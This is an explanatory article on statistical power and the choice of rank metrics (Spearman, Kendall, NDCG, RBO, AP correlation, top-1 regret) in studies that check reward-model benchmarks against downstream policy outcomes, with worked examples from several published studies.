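# Statistical power in studies that test benchmarks against downstream outcomes

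## What is being tested when a benchmark is checked against outcomes?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which a model earns a score. Developers use the score as a stand-in for an outcome that is more expensive to measure, such as how well a chatbot serves its users after a full round of training. A study that tests how well the stand-in works is usually called a meta-evaluation. Most meta-evaluations in machine learning take a small number of models, often fewer than twenty, and report how closely their benchmark scores agree with their outcomes. Statistical power is the probability that such a study detects a relationship of a given size if the relationship exists. With few models, that probability is low, and close agreement can also occur by chance.

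Reward models are a good example because measuring the outcome is so expensive. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. It learns to do this from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers then use the score to improve a second model, the policy, whose behaviour users eventually see. This family of training methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a team has six candidate reward models and can afford to train a policy with only one. Training six policies and comparing them would settle the choice, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes that full test as the gold standard and as "prohibitively expensive". A benchmark run is much faster, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts its own at about eight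 minutes for a reward model of average size. So the team runs all six on a benchmark and trains with the top scorer.

The outcome to measure depends on how the team will use the reward model. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of response pairs, one chosen and one rejected for each prompt, and a reward model can be used to label them in advance. Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N is the easiest of the three to test on a large scale. Malik and colleagues ran it with 113 reward models and ran PPO with 17.

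### One row per model

Frick and colleagues carried out the full test for nine reward models. They started each time from the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the response that the reward model scored highest as the chosen response and one at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected response. DPO on these nine data sets produced nine policies, which they deployed on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. These votes determined each policy's Arena Score. The benchmark column below shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response a human voter preferred, on a separate set of 16,038 response pairs that excludes ties.

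| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Arena Score of its policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 (1163–1180) |
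| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 (1163–1182) |

The sample size of this study is nine, because the unit of analysis (what counts as one data point) is the reward model. The study tests whether reward models with higher accuracy produce better policies, and the only evidence on that is how the nine models in the table differ from one another. The 16,038 pairs already measure each model's accuracy to within about one percentage point, which is small compared with the ten points between the highest and lowest accuracies. Doubling the number of pairs would narrow that margin a little, and more votes would make the Arena Scores more precise, but neither would add reward models to the sample.

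### Correlation, power and intervals in a five-model example

In an invented study, five reward models score 60, 64, 68, 72 and 76 on a benchmark, and the policies trained with them score 50, 54, 53, 57 and 56 on the outcome. A correlation summarises how closely two lists move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls) to 1 (both rise together). The most common version, Pearson's, measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.87.

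The null hypothesis is that benchmark scores and outcomes are unrelated, so any outcome could equally well have been paired with any score. There are 120 ways to assign five outcomes to five models, and five of them give a correlation of 0.87 or more. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation this high about 4 percent of the time, or 8 percent in a two-sided test, which also counts strongly negative correlations. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5 percent, so the invented study's result is not significant in a two-sided test.

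Power is the probability that a study finds a significant correlation when one exists. If the true correlation across all reward models of this kind were 0.8, which most people would call strong, fewer than half of repeated studies of five models would find a significant correlation.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The standard approximation for a Pearson correlation gives −0.07 to 0.99 for the five models, so the data are about as compatible with a useless benchmark as with a nearly perfect one. The interval does not mean that the true correlation has a 95 percent probability of lying in this particular range. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical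 training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to errors of this sort.

The same arithmetic on the nine real rows gives a correlation of 0.71 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.93, which barely excludes zero. The approximation treats the rows as independent, but three pairs of these reward models share a developer, so an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

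A significance test can be misleading if it counts the wrong unit. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared automatic scores for generated text with human ratings. Across sentences, every correlation was significant. Across systems, the only automatic metric that correlated significantly with a human rating was METEOR, a word-matching metric, and only with ratings of meaning. Significance is easier to reach across sentences because there are many more sentences than systems, but someone choosing between systems needs to know whether the correlation holds across systems.

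### Four sources of chance

If someone repeated Frick and colleagues' study from scratch, the correlation would come out different, and there are four separate reasons why.

What is being tested depends partly on the choice of models. Frick and colleagues picked popular, recent, general-purpose reward models that scored well on an earlier benchmark, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. Malik and colleagues limited their PPO runs to reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the results carry over much less securely to reward models unlike the ones tested.

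Training seeds also add variation. A seed is the random starting state of a run, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, which presumably differ only in their seeds. The PPO policies trained with the first pair scored 59.5 and 60.3, and those trained with the second pair scored 54.5 and 55.8. Differences of that size matter because the nine strongest policies in the study all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. With only one run per recipe, the ranking of those nine policies is weak evidence about which recipe to use next time.

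The measured outcome also depends on the prompts and judges that turn a policy's behaviour into a number. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests among nine systems. They compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from human votes, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge, although the systems and responses were the same. When a single judge scores the outcome, the results support conclusions about quality as that judge rates it.

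Finally, researchers must choose which tasks make up the outcome. Malik and colleagues averaged their PPO results over nine tasks. In their best-of-N experiments, the benchmark tracked some tasks, including IFEval (exact instruction-following) and PopQA (factual questions), noticeably less well than others. Replacing a few tasks therefore changes the correlation. When a study has only one or two outcome tasks, readers cannot tell how much the correlation would differ on a third.

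Addressing one of these sources does not address the other three. For example, a study with twenty seeds per model but only one judge still depends entirely on that judge.

### Agreement on single responses and agreement on rankings

The benchmark column in the table is accuracy on single pairs of responses, which measures item-level agreement. The same data also yield a different score, system-level agreement. The pairs come from 20 language models, so one can combine a reward model's preferences into a ranking of those models and compare it with the human ranking. The same distinction exists in information retrieval, the study of search engines, where *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) separates agreement on the relevance of individual documents from agreement on the ranking of search systems.

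*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out both in symbols. Let m models each respond to n test samples, let X and Y be the tables of scores from two evaluation methods, and let C be any correlation function:

- sample-level: r = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), which correlates the m scores within each sample and then averages over samples;
- system-level: r = C(X̄, Ȳ), which averages each model's scores over the samples first and then correlates once, over m points.

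The order of averaging makes a large difference. In Frick and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest item-level accuracy of the evaluators they tested, 56.6 percent, but its ranking of the 20 language models has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Athene-RM-70B is ten percentage points more accurate on single pairs, but its rank correlation is slightly lower, at 0.93.

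A judge that is usually right can still rank two systems wrongly if its errors favour one of them. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60 percent of prompts and system B on the rest. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time, with random errors, will pick A on 52 percent of prompts on average. Over 10,000 prompts, that is enough to rank A first almost every time. Now suppose the systems are closer, with A better on 52 percent of prompts, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time but all its errors favour B. This judge will pick A on only 47 percent of prompts on average, and adding prompts makes it more likely to rank B first.

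The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on how the errors are spread across systems. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and tests 48 judge set-ups on 63 systems. The set-ups that did better on single responses were not always better at ranking systems. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) measures the two kinds of error for machine translation. The metric BERTScore disagreed with human raters about which of two translation systems was better on 10.2 percent of pairs. Systematic bias accounted for 8.6 of those points and the metric's random variation for 1.3, so a larger test set would have removed very little of the error.

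A metric can also rank systems well because it makes one crude distinction reliably. BLEU, an older translation metric based on word overlap, had system-level correlations above 0.9 and segment-level correlations below 0.5 for translation into English. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) suggests that such a metric may reliably give bad output low scores but fail to separate average output from good. Han and Kim's judges show a similar gap. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on single verdicts, had a median of 0.22, yet two of the five judges reached a tau of 0.89. Nine systems are too few to explain why some judges ranked them less well. For every judge, the observed tau was within the range that purely random errors would produce, so the rankings alone could not show whether a judge was biased or merely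 noisy.

The level a benchmark should measure depends on how its scores will be used. A leaderboard needs correct rankings, while training mostly needs correct comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues on this basis for matching the level to the use. Frick and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since item-level accuracy was their best predictor of the Arena Score and the system-level rank correlations had almost no relationship with it (about −0.05 for the Spearman version, computed from their published figures). The finding is plausible and has a plausible mechanism, but it rests on the same nine rows of data as the study's other results.

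### Three claims that one correlation has to carry

Authors cite a correlation between benchmark and outcome in support of three different claims, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest claim such a study can test is that reward models with higher benchmark scores tend to yield better outcomes. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-N performance over 113 reward models, which leaves no serious doubt that the two are associated for models and tasks like theirs.

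The team with six reward models needs the top scorer on the benchmark to be the best one to train with, or close to it, and a high correlation does not guarantee this. In the invented five-model study, the correlation is 0.87, yet the model with the top benchmark score produces only the second-best policy, one point below the best. The gap can be much larger. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score gave the best result in best-of-N sampling, but its PPO policy ranked fifteenth, at 54.5, barely above the starting score of 54.1. The best PPO policy came from the reward model ranked thirteenth on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to the top scorer having been trained from a different base model than the policy. In Frick and colleagues' table, the top scorer did produce the top policy. That is encouraging,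 but it is a single result, and with nine models it would happen by chance one time in nine.

The third claim is that a benchmark predicts outcomes better than a rival does. Papers that introduce a benchmark usually make this claim. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a significantly higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks have. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.947 for a score that takes a reward model's stated reasoning into account, and weak correlations for plain label accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found a significant relationship for its own benchmark (r² above 0.6, p below 0.001) but none for the rival M-RewardBench (r² below 0.1, p above 0.05).

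A study can test whether one benchmark predicts outcomes better than another by estimating the difference between their correlations with those outcomes on the same models, with a confidence interval for that difference. Finding that only one correlation is significant does not test this, because the correlations' separate intervals are wide and can overlap a good deal even when only one excludes zero. The two benchmarks also share their outcomes, so a policy that did well by luck shifts both correlations at once.

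## What do the rank metrics measure, and what does chance score?

The measure of agreement a study reports can affect whether a benchmark appears to predict outcomes better than its rivals. Some measures count every model equally, while others depend mostly on whether the benchmark ranks the best model first. A benchmark that ranks models at random averages 0 on Spearman's correlation, but in the study below it averages 0.70 on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research. That study has only six reward models, so readers can check every number by hand.

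### Six reward models, two outcomes

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants from an answer. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a list of aspects the user wants covered. A language model wrote one response using this list and a second under instructions to avoid the listed aspects. A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the first response higher. Human annotators rated how well the responses covered the user's aspects on a scale from 1 to 5. The first responses averaged at least 4.84 and the second at most 1.49. The second responses still averaged 4.3 or more for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the two mostly differ in whether they suit the user.

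The paper gives accuracies for 22 reward models but measures outcomes for only six, each of which outputs a single numerical score. For best-of-N, a small policy (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) generated 16 responses per question and each reward model picked one. For PPO, the same policy was trained on each reward model's scores. A larger model from the same family then judged how well the answers covered each user's aspects. The table averages the three domains and lists the reward models in benchmark order, with outcome ranks in brackets.

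| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-N score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.2261 (1) | 0.3332 (1) |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5 | 0.1871 (5) | 0.1419 (4) |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9 | 0.1904 (3) | 0.1653 (3) |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8 | 0.1895 (4) | 0.0933 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.1793 (6) | 0.0768 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.2193 (2) | 0.3287 (2) |

The policy scores 0.136 with no selection or training, so PPO with InternLM2-20B or Skywork-3B made it worse.

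The paper compares its benchmark with two earlier ones, Chatbot Arena-Personalized and PRISM-Personalized (Arena and PRISM below). It does not print the order in which they rank the six models, but only one order for each reproduces its published results:

- Arena: InternLM2-20B, InternLM2-1.8B, InternLM2-7B, Skywork-1B, Skywork-3B, Skywork-8B.
- PRISM: InternLM2-20B, InternLM2-7B, InternLM2-1.8B, Skywork-1B, Skywork-8B, Skywork-3B.

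Both put InternLM2-20B first, although it gives the worst result in best-of-N and in PPO.

### Measures that treat every model alike

Pearson's r, the correlation in the five-model example, uses the scores themselves. With benchmark scores xᵢ, outcomes yᵢ and means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Pearson's r averages 0 over random shuffles of the outcomes. For the six models it is −0.27 with best-of-N and −0.34 with PPO, so by this measure higher accuracy goes with slightly worse outcomes. The negative sign comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which gives the second-best outcomes even though its accuracy is more than eleven points below any other model's. Without that model, r for best-of-N is 0.91. *Personalized RewardBench* does not report Pearson's r.

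Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. If no models tie and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

rho = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

The best-of-N ranks, read down the table, are 1, 5, 3, 4, 6, 2, and the benchmark ranks are 1 to 6. The differences are 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and their squares sum to 26, so rho = 1 − 156/210 = 0.257, as the paper reports. For PPO the squares sum to 22 and rho is 0.371. Rho has the same range and chance average as r. It is positive here because ranking reduces the influence of InternLM2-1.8B, which is last on the benchmark whether it trails by one point or by eleven.

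Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the benchmark and the outcome put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Six models make 15 pairs. InternLM2-7B ranks first in both lists, so its five pairs are concordant. Of the remaining ten pairs, four are concordant and six are discordant, so tau = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. For PPO, tau is 0.33.

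Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 9 out of 15, or 60 percent. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages one half by chance. It contains the same information as tau, which equals 2p − 1 when p is the pairwise accuracy (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*), but it is easier to interpret. Someone who picks two of these reward models at random and trusts the benchmark to choose between them will be right three times in five. The benchmark's own accuracy is a separate measure, computed on pairs of responses.

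*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared r, rho and tau on 30 data sets of human ratings and 32 automatic metrics for generated text. Pearson's r was best at telling two metrics apart and at ranking the metrics consistently across two halves of the data, followed by rho and then tau. For a study with few models, this is a reason to use the scores rather than only their order. But a single extreme model can affect r more than rho or tau, as the change from −0.27 to 0.91 shows, so a study that reports r should also include a scatter plot.

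### Measures that weight the top of the list

Swapping the fifth and sixth models lowers Kendall's tau as much as swapping the first and second. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One evaluation method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Tau is 0.64 for both, although the first method misorders the best four systems and the second misorders the worst four.

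They also found the problem in real data from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Judging only each system's top document, which saves a great deal of labour, gave a ranking with a tau of 0.73 against the full ranking. Tau was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but −0.38 among the ten best, so this ranking would have been a poor way to find the best system.

**Weighted tau** gives each pair a weight and divides the concordant weight minus the discordant weight by the total:

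weighted tau = (Σ concordant weights − Σ discordant weights) / Σ all weights.

Weighted tau runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 by chance. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the weight of a pair is 1/(a + b), where a and b are the models' positions in one of the lists. The pair of first and second models gets a weight of 1/3, and the pair of fifth and sixth gets 1/11. Pairs that include the top model carry 45 percent of the total weight, compared with 33 percent in ordinary tau. The published value for best-of-N, 0.341, uses positions from the benchmark order. Using the outcome order gives 0.277, so a study needs to state which list sets the weights. Yilmaz and colleagues object that researchers have to choose such weights arbitrarily in advance.

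**AP correlation**, their alternative, is named after average precision, a standard score for search results. For each model below the first in the benchmark order, it takes the share of the models above it that really belong above it. With C(i) as the number of correctly placed models above position i,

tau_AP = [2/(n − 1)] · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1.

In the best-of-N case, the shares for positions two to six are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1/5. Their average is 0.673, so tau_AP is 0.347. A mistake near the top lowers tau_AP more because each share there is computed over fewer models. In the eight-system example, tau_AP is 0.24 for the method that scrambles the best systems and 0.77 for the other. tau_AP ranges from −1 to 1, averages 0 for random rankings, and equals tau on average if errors are spread evenly over the list.

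AP correlation is asymmetric because it treats one list as the truth. Swapping the benchmark and the outcome gives 0.287 here, and the symmetric version, which averages the two directions, gives 0.317. In a meta-evaluation the outcome is the truth, so the one-directional form is appropriate. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) shows that AP correlation is a weighted tau in which a pair's weight depends on the position of only one of its members.

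**NDCG** comes from web search, where assessors grade how relevant each document is. Users look less often at documents further down, so each document's contribution shrinks with its position. The usual formula, as in Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, is

DCG = Σᵢ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), and NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal order),

where relᵢ is the relevance of the item in position i. *Personalized RewardBench* has no relevance grades, so it makes them from outcome ranks. The best of six models gets 6 and the worst gets 1, and the numerators become 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. In benchmark order, the best-of-N calculation is

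63/1 + 3/1.585 + 15/2 + 7/2.322 + 1/2.585 + 31/2.807 = 86.84.

The ideal order gives 94.59, so the ratio is 0.918, which matches the published value. The ratio ranges from 0.50, for the exact reverse of the true order, to 1.

The choice of grades matters a great deal. The numerators 63 and 31 give InternLM2-7B about twice the gain of InternLM2-1.8B, although their best-of-N scores differ by 3 percent. An order alone does not determine how far apart the grades should be, a point *Rank-Deviation Quality* (Zhou, Moschitti and Class, 2026) makes about graded metrics in general. A study that has outcome measurements could use those as the gains instead.

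**Rank-biased overlap (RBO)** compares the sets of models at the top of two lists. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some members, such as the results of two search engines. Let A_d be the share of the top d items that the lists have in common. Then

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · A_d,

where the sum has no last term and p, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top. RBO is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. *Personalized RewardBench* sets p to 0.8 and stops the sum at the sixth model. For the benchmark and best-of-N orders:

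| Depth d | Models shared by both top-d sets | A_d | Contribution to RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.066 |

The total before rounding is 0.573. Stopping the sum at depth six lowers the maximum score, which two identical lists would get, to 1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.738. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search results, notes that identical lists of five score about 0.41 when p is 0.9. It treats the truncated value as a lower bound, which makes sense if the rest of each list is unknown. Here both lists contain all six models, so the agreement at every greater depth is 1, and completing the sum adds 0.262 to every score and restores the maximum of 1.

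### Ties and near-ties

Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B differ by 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark, while each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The benchmark doesn't reliably show which model is better, but every rank measure above counts their order as certain. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) criticizes rank correlations in general for ignoring whether differences between scores are statistically significant.

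One remedy is to treat the two models as tied. Pearson's r needs no change, since it is calculated from scores rather than ranks. For Spearman's rho, both models get the average of the ranks they occupy, here 3.5, which lowers rho from 0.257 to 0.232.

Kendall's tau has two standard versions. Tau-a counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps it in the denominator, while tau-b also shrinks the denominator:

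tau-a = (C − D)/P, and tau-b = (C − D)/√[(P − T₁)(P − T₂)],

where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each list. With the two Skywork models tied, tau-a is 2/15 = 0.133 and tau-b is 2/√(14 × 15) = 0.138. The two drift further apart as ties multiply. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain when to use each. Tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties at random, and it suits a comparison of one ranking with a reference. Tau-b corrects for the information that ties remove, and it suits two rankings of equal standing. Since the outcome is the reference in a meta-evaluation, tau-a is usually the better choice, although many studies report tau-b.

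*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) derives the same two versions for AP correlation. Averaging over both ways of breaking the Skywork tie lowers AP correlation from 0.347 to 0.280. It also lowers weighted tau to 0.282, but NDCG falls only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.915.

RBO has three versions, which handle ties differently. Webber and colleagues' original version lets tied items share the higher position, which gives 0.561 in this case. Corsi and Urbano add two more. One averages over tie-breaks, which gives 0.552, and the other corrects for lost information as tau-b does. They warn against breaking ties by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order, because applying the same rule to both lists makes them look more alike than they are.

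The uncertain order of the models affects rho. *Personalized RewardBench* lists the six models' original accuracies again in a separate check on paraphrased responses, and there Skywork-8B ranks fourth instead of second. With that order, rho for best-of-N would be 0.43 instead of 0.26.

### What random orders score

Six models have 720 possible orders, so one can work out exactly what a benchmark with no information would score.

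Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 237 give a rho of 0.257 or more, and the two-sided p-value is 0.66. For PPO, where rho is 0.371, the p-value is 0.50. A tau of 0.20 is no stronger as evidence, since 259 orders give a tau at least that high. A rho from one study and a tau from another are not directly comparable because they are on different scales. Over random orders of six models, rho has a standard deviation of 0.45 and tau has one of 0.35, so a rho of 0.26 and a tau of 0.20 are about equally unremarkable.

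NDCG and RBO both average well above 0 when models are ordered at random. For NDCG, the average gain at each position is (63 + 31 + 15 + 7 + 3 + 1)/6 = 20. Multiplying by the sum of the position discounts, 3.305, and dividing by the ideal 94.59 gives an average NDCG of 0.699. For RBO, two random orders of six models have an average agreement of d/6 at depth d. With p at 0.8 and the sum stopped at depth six, the average RBO is 0.353. A useless benchmark would therefore average well above 0 on both metrics, and stopping the sum at depth six also keeps RBO's maximum below 1.

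The average NDCG of a random ranking depends on the formula and the number of models. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a simplified definition in which the gains are the relevance grades themselves. Under that definition, random orders of six models graded 6 to 1 average 0.852. The paper also proves that when relevance grades come from a fixed set, NDCG with the usual logarithmic discount approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list grows. NDCG can still distinguish better methods from worse ones on long lists, but a score of 0.95 alone is little evidence that a ranking is good.

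Karmaker and Feng propose building the expected score of a random ranking into the metric as its lower bound. They had search in mind, where a query with mostly relevant documents gives even a random ranking a high score. A simple rescaling in the same spirit is

(observed − chance average) / (maximum − chance average).

The rescaling turns the NDCG of 0.918 into 0.73 and the RBO of 0.573 into 0.57, so that a benchmark at chance level scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. It does not address sampling error, so a study of six models still needs the full list of random orders to show how often a random order scores as well as the benchmark.

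For *Personalized RewardBench*, a random order has a 13 percent chance (93 of 720 orders) of an NDCG at least as high as the benchmark's 0.918, and a 10 percent chance (72 of 720) of an RBO at least as high as its 0.573. All of these orders are among the 120 that put InternLM2-7B first. No order with another model on top can have an NDCG above 0.875 or an RBO above 0.538. Keeping InternLM2-7B first and shuffling the other five models would give an average NDCG of 0.944 and an average RBO of 0.579, both slightly higher than the benchmark's. Rho among those five models is −0.30. The benchmark's high NDCG therefore comes from choosing the right top model, and its order of the other five is no better than chance.

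AP correlation has no such floor, but in 2008 Yilmaz and colleagues had not yet worked out its distribution under chance, which a significance test needs. A study with six models can get this distribution by listing all 720 possible orders, of which 126, or 17.5 percent, reach 0.347. Larger studies can draw a few thousand random orders instead. The same method works for every measure in this section.

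### Where the lead over the rivals comes from

The next table gives the best-of-N results for all three benchmarks. The NDCG, RBO, weighted tau and rho values match the published ones, and the others are calculated from the rankings given earlier. Top-1 regret is the outcome of the best available model minus the outcome of the model ranked first by the benchmark, so lower is better.

| Measure | New benchmark | Arena | PRISM | Average of random orders |
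|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 9/15 | 9/15 | 9/15 | 7.5/15 |
| Weighted tau | 0.341 | −0.074 | 0.017 | 0 |
| AP correlation | 0.347 | −0.113 | 0.007 | 0 |
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.659 | 0.702 | 0.699 |
| RBO, stopped at six | 0.573 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.353 |
| Top-1 regret | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.027 |

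The three benchmarks have the same Kendall's tau, since each orders nine of the fifteen pairs correctly. For PPO, PRISM and the new benchmark each order ten pairs correctly, while Arena orders eight. *Personalized RewardBench* does not report Kendall's tau, and its own benchmark comes out ahead on all four measures that the paper does report.

The new benchmark's RBO is 0.200 higher than both rivals', and the whole lead comes from the first term of the sum. At depth one, the new benchmark agrees with the outcome and the rivals do not. From depth two to depth six, the agreement is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1 for all three benchmarks. The lead therefore depends only on which model is ranked first, and it equals 1 − p, where p is a constant that the authors chose. It would have been 0.100 with p at 0.9 and 0.500 with p at 0.5.

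The rivals' NDCG values of 0.659 and 0.702, out of a maximum of 1, are at chance level. Yet both rivals rank five of the six models almost perfectly, with only one neighbouring pair reversed. Their one large mistake is putting the worst model, InternLM2-20B, first, which lowers their scores because NDCG gives the first position the most weight. With that model left out, rho for best-of-N is 0.9 for each rival and 0.1 for the new benchmark.

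The paper states that its benchmark "reliably orders models across the entire quality spectrum", citing rho values of 0.257 and 0.371. Both values are well within the range of chance, and most of the agreement comes from the top model. The paper defends its use of six models on the grounds that each accuracy is based on many response pairs, but those pairs do not increase the number of models compared. Its results support the narrower claim that the new benchmark picked the best of the six reward models, while both rival benchmarks picked the worst.

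### When only the best model will be used

That narrower statement may still be what a developer needs. A team that trains one policy with one reward model does not care whether the benchmark confuses fourth place with fifth. Arena ranks the other five models well, but this team would have followed it to InternLM2-20B and ended PPO with a policy at 0.077, worse than before training, instead of one at 0.333. A measure that scores the benchmarks equally, as Kendall's tau does for best-of-N, does not show the difference that matters to this team.

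Top-1 regret measures this loss directly. It ranges from 0 to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Picking a model at random gives an average regret equal to the best outcome minus the mean outcome. In PPO, this chance regret is 0.143, compared with 0 for the new benchmark and 0.256 for the rivals. If several models tie for first place on the benchmark, the natural choice is to average their regrets.

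Regret also handles near-ties in the outcome better than NDCG and RBO do. InternLM2-7B beats InternLM2-1.8B by only 0.007 in best-of-N and 0.005 in PPO, so a benchmark that picked InternLM2-1.8B would have a regret close to zero. Its NDCG and RBO scores would still be lower for missing the best model, because both are computed from ranks.

The drawback of any top-weighted measure is that it uses less of an already small data set. If another run of the experiment reversed those two models in best-of-N, the new benchmark's NDCG would fall from 0.918 to 0.700, which is chance level, and its RBO would fall to 0.373, equal to the rivals'. Kendall's tau would fall from 0.20 to 0.07, because only one pair would change order. This reversal could realistically happen, since InternLM2-1.8B already has the better best-of-N score for arts questions and the better PPO score for questions about society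 and culture.

Such a reversal does not change regret, but regret depends on a single choice, which a random guess would get right one time in six. InternLM2-7B is best in both best-of-N and PPO, which adds a little evidence, but less than a second set of models would, because both tests use the same reward models, starting policy and judge. If the team could not use InternLM2-7B, perhaps because of its licence, it would turn to the benchmark's second choice, Skywork-8B, which ranks fourth of the remaining five in best-of-N.

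AP correlation is a reasonable compromise for studies of this size. It gives more weight to the top of the ranking but still uses the rest. Over random orders of six models, its standard deviation is 0.36, almost the same as tau's. RBO is harder to justify here, since its main advantage is that it can compare lists with different members. Zhou and colleagues note that rho and tau need the same items in both lists, and that computing them only on shared items ignores any item missing from one list. This is a serious problem for search results, but it doesn't arise in a study that trains one policy with each reward model, because every model appears in both lists.

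### Which metric suits which claim

It is best for researchers to choose a measure before seeing the results, because in this case one measure gives a tie and another gives a large lead. They should also publish the individual scores so that readers can compute the other measures.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Score of a useless benchmark | Main weakness with few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes rise steadily with benchmark scores | Pearson's r, with a scatter plot | 0 on average | One extreme model can reverse the sign |
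| Models that score higher tend to have better outcomes | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-a | 0 on average | Near-ties count as known differences |
| The benchmark can choose between two models | Pairwise accuracy | 1/2 on average | The pairs overlap, so 15 pairs are not 15 independent observations |
| The order is right, above all near the top | AP correlation, with the outcome as reference | 0 on average | The first few positions rest on very few comparisons |
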